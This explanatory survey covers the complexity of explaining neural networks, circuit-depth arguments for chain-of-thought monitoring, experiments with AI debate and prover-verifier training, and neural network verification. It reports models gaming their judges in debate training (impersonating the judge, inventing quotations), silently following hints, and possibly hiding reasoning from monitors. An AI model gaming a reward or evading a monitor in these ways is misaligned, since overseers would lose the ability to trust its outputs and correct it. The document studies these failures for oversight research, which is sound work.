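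Adolfi and colleagues prove that many questions about subnetworks are NP-hard and that some are $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. They call a subnetwork sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when it runs on its own. The basic question is whether a sufficient subnetwork with at most $u$ neurons exists. In the local version, the subnetwork has to match the network only on a given input. Checking a candidate takes one run, but there are exponentially many candidates, and the problem is NP-hard. In the global version, the subnetwork has to match on every input, so the question has the same "there exists, for all" form as the smallest sufficient reason problem. Adolfi and colleagues also ask which neurons every sufficient subnetwork must contain, which neurons the network can't do without, and which neurons can change its behaviour if someone replaces their activations.

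The search could still be easier in shallow networks or for small subnetworks. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of its running time depends only on some parameter $k$ that stays small in practice. For example, an algorithm can find a set of $k$ vertices that touches every edge of a graph in time proportional to the size of the graph times $2^k$, which is 1,024 when $k=10$. By contrast, trying every set of five neurons in a network of 10,000 requires about $8\times10^{17}$ checks, and each additional neuron multiplies this by more than 1,000.

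Adolfi and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture, that many of the questions are not fixed-parameter tractable when the parameters are features of the network, such as its depth, or of the subnetwork. Bounding both depth and width makes exhaustive search possible only because it bounds the size of the whole network. Depth can still affect how hard a problem is. Barceló and colleagues show that, under a related conjecture and with limits on the precision of the weights, finding the minimum change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

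Allowing approximate answers doesn't generally make the hard questions tractable either. For these questions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest subnetwork, as well as methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum size given more time. They also rule out methods that use randomness to give the right answer with high probability, and methods that are wrong on only a small number of inputs. Ruling out arbitrarily close approximation doesn't by itself exclude a method that always finds a subnetwork at most twice the minimum size.

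The search becomes tractable if the overseer asks for less. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four degrees of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six components that takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The components compute

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network combines all six with $\oplus$. The repeated components cancel, so the output is always $x_2$.

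| Degree of minimality | Requirement for a sufficient subnetwork | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4,v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2,v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller subnetwork is sufficient | $v_1$ |

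The locally minimal example contains two unnecessary components, $v_2$ and $v_3$. Removing either one alone breaks the subnetwork because they cancel each other, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which is sufficient. If adding components could never break a sufficient subnetwork, every locally minimal subnetwork would also be subset-minimal.

Adolfi and colleagues showed that binary search finds a quasi-minimal subnetwork quickly. The method puts the components in any order and removes them from the front. The subnetwork works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more component breaks it. For 10,000 components, binary search finds such a point in about 14 checks. Finding a locally minimal subnetwork can take on the order of $10^8$ checks, because removing one component may make it possible to remove another that was necessary before.

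A quasi-minimal subnetwork gives the overseer one component whose removal would break it, but the subnetwork may be far too large to serve as an explanation. In the example, if the search removes components in order from $v_1$ to $v_6$, removing $v_1$ breaks the network, so the search returns all six components, including $v_6$, which always outputs 0.

The total work also depends on how hard each check is. If the subnetwork has to match the network on a finite list of inputs, each check runs both on the list. Hadad and colleagues require a match throughout a continuous region around those inputs. They place the network and the subnetwork side by side with the same input and use a verifier to determine whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. Each check is therefore a verification problem of the kind Katz and colleagues studied, so even one of the 14 checks may be infeasible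 in the worst case.

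## Circuit-depth bounds and the need for models to reason in writing

A network's weights are hard to explain, but that matters less if the model writes out its reasoning. Many language models now produce a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before answering, and a monitor (a person or another AI) can read it. Circuit complexity gives a reason to think that models need this text. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, can perform only a limited number of sequential steps between one token and the next.

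### What a transformer can compute before it writes a token

The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a computation takes with unlimited parallel processing. The class $\text{TC}^0$ contains the problems that threshold-gate circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs, counts how many are 1, and compares that count with a fixed number. These circuits can multiply, sort, or compute the parity of $n$ bits without getting deeper as $n$ grows.

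A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one such pass can solve only problems in $\text{TC}^0$, assuming the model stores each number with $O(\log n)$ bits when the input has $n$ tokens. The small network then works on about $c\log n$ bits, which have only $n^c$ possible values, so a lookup table of polynomial size can replace it. Attention adds up $n$ numbers, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. Each layer therefore needs only constant depth, and because the number of layers is fixed, so does the whole pass.

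For very long inputs, the assumed precision exceeds that of real models, which use a fixed number of bits, such as 16 or 32. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program assumed infinite precision. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism, which also makes transformers fast to train. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them inside $\text{TC}^0$.

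### Composing a list of permutations

Suppose there are five cups in a row and a list of $n$ instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction is one of the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, which form a group called $A_5$. The task is to say where the cups end up.

The order of the cup instructions matters, so threshold gates can't find the answer just by counting how often each instruction appears, as they could if the instructions only turned a dial by various amounts. One can instead combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions, but the number of rounds still grows with $\log_2 n$.

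David Barrington showed in 1989 why a constant-depth method is unlikely. His construction uses two suitable rearrangements of the cups, $a$ and $b$, to compute "$x$ and $y$" for two bits $x$ and $y$. It performs $a$, then $b$, then undoes $a$, then undoes $b$, but skips both steps involving $a$ if $x$ is 0 and both steps involving $b$ if $y$ is 0. If either bit is 0, the remaining steps cancel, so the cups end up out of their starting order only when both bits are 1. Nesting this construction turns any Boolean formula into a list of rearrangements.

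Composing permutations is therefore as hard as any problem in $\text{NC}^1$, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to $\log n$. A constant-depth threshold circuit for the cups problem would make $\text{TC}^0$ equal to $\text{NC}^1$, contrary to a standard conjecture.

The task becomes easy if the model writes down the arrangement after each instruction. Each new token then depends only on the previous arrangement and the next instruction, so computing it takes one lookup in a table of $60\times60=3{,}600$ entries. Each pass is still shallow, but the whole computation now has a depth of $n$ passes.

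*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the task is hard on random lists too. Inserting a random rearrangement and its inverse between each pair of neighbours makes any list look random, so a shallow circuit that beat guessing on random lists could be used to build another that solved every list. So under a slightly stronger form of the conjecture, the accuracy of any fixed transformer that doesn't reason in writing falls towards 1/60, or 1.7%, as the list grows.

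He and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. Four-layer models that wrote down every arrangement were always right on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written steps with uninformative text, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%. Models trained to answer without writing down steps could follow about 8 instructions with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

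### How the power grows with the number of written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what transformers gain from writing. Let $\text{CoT}(t)$ be the class of problems that some transformer can decide with $t$ written tokens. Then

$$\text{TIME}(t)\subseteq\text{CoT}(t)\subseteq\text{SPACE}(t+\log n),$$

where TIME and SPACE are the problems that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, can solve within that order of time or memory. For the left-hand side, each token records one step of the machine, and the transformer looks back through its tokens to work out what the machine's memory contains.

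| Written steps | What transformers can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\text{TC}^0$ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Only problems solvable with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can decide, including the cup problem |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
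| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

The upper bounds on what transformers can compute assume numerical precision of order $\log(n+t)$ bits. The constructions that show what transformers can compute also assume a slight change to layer normalisation and an idealised form of attention, which gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest. These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training would find them.

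### The argument for monitoring

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, use these limits to argue that overseers can learn something from reading a model's chain of thought. The argument has three premises:

1. The tasks that overseers worry about require long serial computations.
2. A transformer can perform a long serial computation only by passing information through the tokens it writes.
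3. A monitor can understand those tokens.

If all three hold, a monitor can see at least some of the reasoning behind those tasks.

The architecture supports the claim that serial computation must pass through written tokens, since nothing else carries information from a later layer back to an earlier one. But it is much harder to show that a particular task needs more depth than one pass provides. He and colleagues still listed $\text{TC}^0\neq\text{NC}^1$ as unproved in September 2026. The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, don't settle this because they concern algebraic circuits. No conjecture is needed to show that a single pass can do hardly better than a coin flip at finding the parity of a long random list, if the number of bits is constant and the model rounds after every operation.

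Proving the conjecture wouldn't help much with models of realistic size. Pairing up a million cup instructions takes only 20 rounds, so a model with 100 layers could in principle do it without writing anything, using five layers per round. The cup problem is therefore a clean test of the theory but a poor example of a task that a large model must do in writing. Problems with no known fast parallel method are better candidates. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve this problem in general.

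Experiments show that current models often need to write out their reasoning, though not always because of limited circuit depth. He et al. let open-weight models finish reasoning about mathematics problems, then replaced the reasoning with filler and made the models answer immediately. On the MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

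They also described the $A_5$ task in words, as rotations of an object. Qwen3-32B got 62% right with four rotations when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, no Qwen3 model scored above 3% at any length, even though a small four-layer transformer trained for the task could follow about 30 steps. The Qwen3 models did equally badly without writing on two similar tasks that shallow circuits can solve. Their failure therefore reflects what they have learned to do without writing, which further training could change.

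The weakest premise is that worrying tasks need long serial computations. A model may need to write to plan a complicated attack on a computer network, but it could decide within a single pass to give a false answer to a question or leave a familiar bug in a program. Even in a long task, the theorems don't establish which parts of the reasoning appear in the text. A model could write out all the difficult engineering and never mention why it chose one design over another.

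Tests with hints support this distinction between easy and hard tasks. Researchers put a hint to the answer in the prompt and check whether the model uses it without acknowledging it. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* tested 11 models from six families, replicating work by Scott Emmons and colleagues. The models silently followed simple hints at well above the baseline rate, but the rate was near the baseline for hints that required computation. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can therefore miss simple influences on an answer.

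### Whether a monitor can understand the text

The theorems guarantee only that information passes through the tokens. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tokens could have meanings people can't decode. As far as circuit depth is concerned, the shuffled permutations in a proof carry information as well as a page of plain English does. The reason to expect readable text is that models learn to write by imitating people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that this reason weakens if developers greatly increase later training that rewards only correct answers.

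So far, reading the chain of thought has helped monitors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors do better when models reason at greater length, and that monitoring the chain of thought works far better than monitoring only actions and final outputs. In the tests, monitors had to tell whether researchers had changed the prompt, which steps led to a correct answer, or whether the response had some property. A monitor that does well on these questions can still miss other things because, as *Monitoring monitorability* points out, the chain of thought isn't the model's full computation.

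Emmons and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2025, using tasks that models did well only if they reasoned in writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the models struggled to evade a monitor while doing the task well. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a similar limitation. Neither result follows from the depth theorems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that models trained specifically to hide their reasoning would eventually succeed.

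### Measuring opaque serial depth

Layer count is a crude measure of how much a model can compute without writing out its reasoning, because designers can divide the same computation into layers in different ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead define opaque serial depth as the circuit depth needed to compute the model's steps from one interpretable point to the next. In an ordinary transformer, these points are the input and output tokens.

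Each gate takes at most two numbers, so adding 4,096 numbers requires a tree of depth 12. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum. For Google's Gemma 3 models at maximum input length, the bounds range from 4,490 for the model with one billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

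The measure shows how much the argument for monitoring depends on the architecture. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $D$ the number of values in each hidden state, $T$ the total number of tokens and $T_c$ the number of reasoning steps.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | $(L+T)\log D$ |
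| Continuous hidden reasoning, which feeds hidden states back in place of words | $L\,T_c(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule for which points count as interpretable. The model must have learned to produce human-understandable output there, and developers must not have added new kinds of output or made the model treat its tokens as a different kind of data. For a standard transformer with input length $S$, the resulting depth is roughly

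$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17).$$

With 100 layers, $D=8{,}192$ and $S=131{,}072$, this is $100\times(52+17+17)=8{,}600$. Doubling $D$ adds only 400. Running all the layers twice before each token, as a looped transformer can, gives 17,200. According to Sheffield and colleagues, that is slightly more than the figure for any open-weight model that reasons in text. Feeding hidden states back for 1,000 steps gives 8.6 million.

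These figures are better for comparing architectures than for deciding what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Much of the depth comes from adding numbers inside matrix multiplications, so a depth of 8,600 doesn't mean 8,600 steps of reasoning, and nobody has worked out which practical tasks would fit within it. Sheffield and colleagues also chose a rule that developers can apply before training, so a model whose written reasoning has become gibberish can still have a low score.

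OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be an early case of greater depth making a model harder to monitor. Its chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier models, and some reports suggested it was a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist said its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but they consider the cause of the drop in monitorability unclear. Outsiders can't calculate the depth of a model whose architecture is secret, so Redwood Research wants AI companies to publish externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

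## Experiments with debate and prover-verifier training

The theorems concern debaters who play optimally and judges who make no mistakes, whereas the experiments use students, non-experts and language models. Most of the studies test whether a judge who reads a debate picks the right answer more often than one who hears from a single adviser. In a few newer studies, experimenters train a model to win debates and measure whether its answers improve.

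### Judges who can't read the text

In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer hard reading questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, read a science-fiction story about 28,000 characters long and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but saw short verified quotes that the debaters chose, and decided when to end the debate.

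The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The team added the consultancies partway through the study, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right about as often in debates (78% of 87) as in consultancies (80% of 76). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. Debate seems to help most when the expert is good at deceiving people.

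Debaters and judges both fell well short of the ideal players in the theorems. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. Judges who said they were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who saw no arguments. Judges became more accurate as debaters were made more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model preferred. Anthropic (2023) had trained debaters by reinforcement learning and found no such trend.

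In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this work, Julian Michael pointed out that an earlier AI judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it needed to. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a judge to give realistic probabilities, then trained a Llama model to debate against itself (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Judge accuracy still rose as models became more skilled at debate, but not as they became more skilled at consultancy.

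The judges in these studies lacked information, whereas most of the theorems concern judges who have the whole question but lack the computing power to answer it. The closest theoretical counterpart is debate query complexity, which counts the bits a judge has to read. Judges in the human debates of Michael and colleagues saw only 3.5% of the story on average, but an honest debater could always find the evidence by rereading the story. Exposing a lie never required solving an infeasible problem, so these experiments could hardly have produced obfuscated arguments.

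### Judges who can see the whole problem

Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton added mathematics, coding and logic problems, judged by a weaker model than the debaters. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) reports that debate beat consultancy in that study but helped little compared with letting the judge answer alone.

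Elasky and colleagues gave the judge both the problem and the proposed answer. One instance of a model wrote and defended the answer, and a second instance, the critic, said whether it agreed. The baseline had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and how much the judge's score changed when the critic was added. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

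| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

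In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

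Removing all the later rounds, so that the judge saw only the answer and one critique, made no measurable difference. In theory, each extra statement can let the judge settle harder problems, but on these tasks one message is enough if the critic can find a short proof of the error. For a wrong program, that proof is an input on which it fails. For a wrong puzzle solution, it is a given example that the solution contradicts. These tasks therefore provide little evidence about the long debates that the PSPACE theorem addresses.

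Debate has also helped human judges when there was no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups that used weighted voting did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

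These improvements are real, but 57.6% is not far above chance. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that rise was 1.0, so it is not evidence of transfer.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar judges, a minority that was right gave in more often than one that was wrong, but in diverse panels it gave in less often. This difference fits the theoretical concern about errors that all judges share.

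Nearly all these studies need questions with known answers to measure accuracy, and even those answers can be unreliable. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update to the work of Elasky and colleagues, reports abandoning several datasets because too many of the answer labels were wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions instead and compared each debater's position with the belief the model had stated beforehand. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. This mildly supports the idea that lying is harder, although a model's sincere belief can be false.

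### Training a model through debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AIs, but for years researchers mostly tested it on models that were already trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the held-out problems by itself and never changed during training. Each training step worked as follows:

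1. The model, playing Alice, reads a problem and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, playing Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
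5. The training algorithm compares several solutions to the same problem, or several critiques of the same solution, and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

The correct answers play no part in this loop. The researchers used them only to measure what the model had learned.

Without Bob, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Alice began inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that model and the one trained without Bob, measured at peak accuracy.

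The two-point gain is small and is based on three runs without Bob and four with him. The stability matters more, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and so need a method that does no harm if they train for too long.

Bob, however, did not become honest. In some runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured attacking them, and he learned to attack them regardless of his instructions. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

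When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its written reasoning, Bob invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. This result fits the theory better than the programming results do, because the extra round helped most when the judge was weakest.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw the same problem in a smaller experiment with a single random seed. Qwen3-30B debated easier mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in emotive language. When it had two turns, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last message, which the other side couldn't answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions,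 but the solutions' accuracy kept improving and ended up between that of a model trained without a critic and that of one trained on the correct answers.

In the theorems, a dishonest Bob loses to an honest Alice because the debate ends with a question that the judge can answer. Here the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right. Even if it finds a mistake in the solution, it may still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. They also used the correct answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. He improved only slowly, even though he could learn to recognise correct solutions, so the judge seems to have limited his progress.

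It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that scored best with the judge. Adding a critic generally improved the selected solutions, but choosing stronger critiques made no detectable difference. However, in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that never learned were no better than no critic.

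The two methods may disagree because selection works on one problem at a time, whereas training can teach Alice a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. An untrained critic may never learn to expose it. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this. When they trained on a fifth of the data, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did.

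One remedy for false critiques is to have another model check them. Li and colleagues report that Shao and colleagues did this in 2025 for large-scale training in mathematics, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the critique. This resembles a debate with an extra round, and it targets the false critiques that Bob learned to make in the other experiments.

### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

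In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate, in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims and Bob estimates their probabilities. The questions came from the same collection of reading problems that Michael and colleagues used. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged in place of a human. Most of the work used one-billion-parameter models, and the largest model had eight billion parameters.

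Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his probabilities did not steadily improve even though he was trained directly on the judge's labels for the subclaims. Alice's reward stayed near or below zero, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't match what gradient-based training can learn, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but their evidence is too weak to support this. If Alice hardly changed, the experiment didn't show what behaviour the incentives would have produced. A one-billion-parameter model that can't split a question into relevant parts can't play the game, whatever the reward. The debates were also shallow and contained no planted flaws, so the study didn't test the protocol's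 defence against obfuscated arguments. It does show that the theorem is far from a working training method.

### Training provers and verifiers

Other researchers have used one prover and trained the verifier as well. In the prover-verifier games that Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, a prover network sends a single message and a verifier network decides whether to accept it. The experiments used small models and simple problems.

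Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024, mainly to make the models' solutions easier for people to follow. A helpful prover tried to convince a small verifier of correct solutions to mathematics problems, and a "sneaky" prover tried to convince it of wrong ones. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the helpful prover became more accurate over several rounds of training and that the verifier became harder to fool.

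Hammond and Adam-Day show that, for some problems, the equilibrium strategies of the single-message game don't form a valid proof system, and that a valid proof system need not be an equilibrium. In their own protocol, the prover and verifier exchange several messages, and the verifier's objective is to minimise its worst-case error across inputs. They prove that a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits first.

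Machine learning usually minimises average error rather than worst-case error. A verifier that wrongly accepts one faulty program in 1,000 has a low average error, but a prover trained to get its programs accepted can learn to submit that kind of program every time. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest training a third network to search for inputs the verifier gets wrong. They tested their protocols on a toy version of the graph isomorphism problem and on checking code with language models.

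Amit and colleagues avoided the problem in 2024 by keeping the verifier fixed. They trained self-proving models to convince a hand-written verifier whose soundness is already proved. One task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, a model can answer 53 and add that $53 = 1\times212 - 1\times159$. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers, and the equation shows that every common divisor must also divide 53. Even a badly trained model can't prove a wrong answer, though it might fail to prove a correct one. This work is the closest match between theorem and experiment in the field, but the method works only where someone can write the verifier down, which nobody can do for questions that depend on human judgement.

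Some studies use the vocabulary of proofs without an adversary. *Trust but Verify* (2026), for example, has a verifier question a prover about multiple-choice answers but assumes that the prover honestly defends its best answer. The paper notes that a strategic prover could defeat the method or even reverse its signal.

### What a fair test of stability would need

None of these experiments tests whether honest arguments are stable, meaning that their conclusions don't hinge on small errors in their subclaims. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that follow-up experiments had too little statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and she wanted the standard for success to be very high reliability rather than a significant improvement over a baseline. An accuracy of 84% against a baseline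 of 74% is a significant improvement, but it falls short of very high reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a protocol errs less than 1% of the time, researchers would need about 300 debates with no wrong verdicts.

They would also need arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find. Guan and Hou recommend deep arguments with hidden flaws, in which some branches take much more work to check than others. The debaters should be equally capable and should know that the conclusion is false, but not which step fails. The experimenters would know where the flaw is because they planted it.

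The main variable would be how the subclaims combine. In one set of arguments, the conclusion would need only a majority of them, with a comfortable margin, and in the other it would need every one. Under prover-estimator debate, a dishonest Alice should gain nothing in either set, while an honest Alice should win reliably in the first and often lose in the second. If she also won reliably in the second, the debaters would have some way of locating flaws that isn't included in the theorems. A third set should contain subclaims that share a source of error, since the majority-vote method assumes independent evidence.

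Such a test would not show how often real questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to the debaters and hidden from the judge. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate. Researchers could collect the best honest arguments on many such questions and use Li and colleagues' measure to calculate the sensitivity of each step. They could then use the share of arguments that stay under a workable limit to estimate how much of the work people want to oversee could be covered by these protocols.

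## Measurements on trained networks

The hardness theorems on verification and explanation concern methods that must work on every network of a given type, including networks built to encode a hard formula. Training produces a much narrower range of networks, and researchers have measured how well verifiers, explanation methods and human auditors perform on some of them. These measurements can't refute a worst-case theorem, which is compatible with success on particular networks, or confirm one, because a better tool might succeed where the tested ones failed.

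### How a verifier proves a property

The best verifiers combine linear relaxation with branch-and-bound. Take a network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and 1 and the output

$$y=\max(0,x)-\tfrac12\max(0,2x).$$

The output is always 0, but suppose a verifier has to prove that it never exceeds 0.1. Bounding each ReLU separately gives only $y\le 1$. Linear relaxation instead bounds each ReLU by a linear function of $x$. Here $\max(0,x)$ is at most $(x+1)/2$, and $\max(0,2x)$ is at least $2\alpha x$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Together these give $y\le\tfrac12+(\tfrac12-\alpha)x$, and choosing $\alpha=\tfrac12$ lowers the bound to 1/2. That is still too high, so the verifier branches, treating $x\ge 0$ and $x\le 0$ as separate cases. Both ReLUs are exactly linear in each case, so the bound falls to 0. A network with $k$ ReLUs whose inputs could have either sign can need up to $2^k$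 cases, but a good bound can settle a group of cases at once.

### What verifiers can solve

A verifier of this kind, α,β-CROWN, won the 2025 round of an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), compares seven tools on 16 main benchmarks and nine additional ones. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, and a wrong answer scores −150. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances on the main benchmarks, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a violation in 1,082. The organizers scheduled the next round for July 2026.

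| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | Correct turn advice throughout a set of positions and speeds |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | Same label for rephrasings of a sentence |
| Image classification, convolutional network | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | Same label after slight changes to any pixels |
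| Image classification, small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | Same label after slight changes to any pixels |

Katz and colleagues verified the same collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Some of their checks took days and others never finished, whereas the competition allows about two minutes for each. Verification methods have improved greatly, although the problem is still NP-complete.

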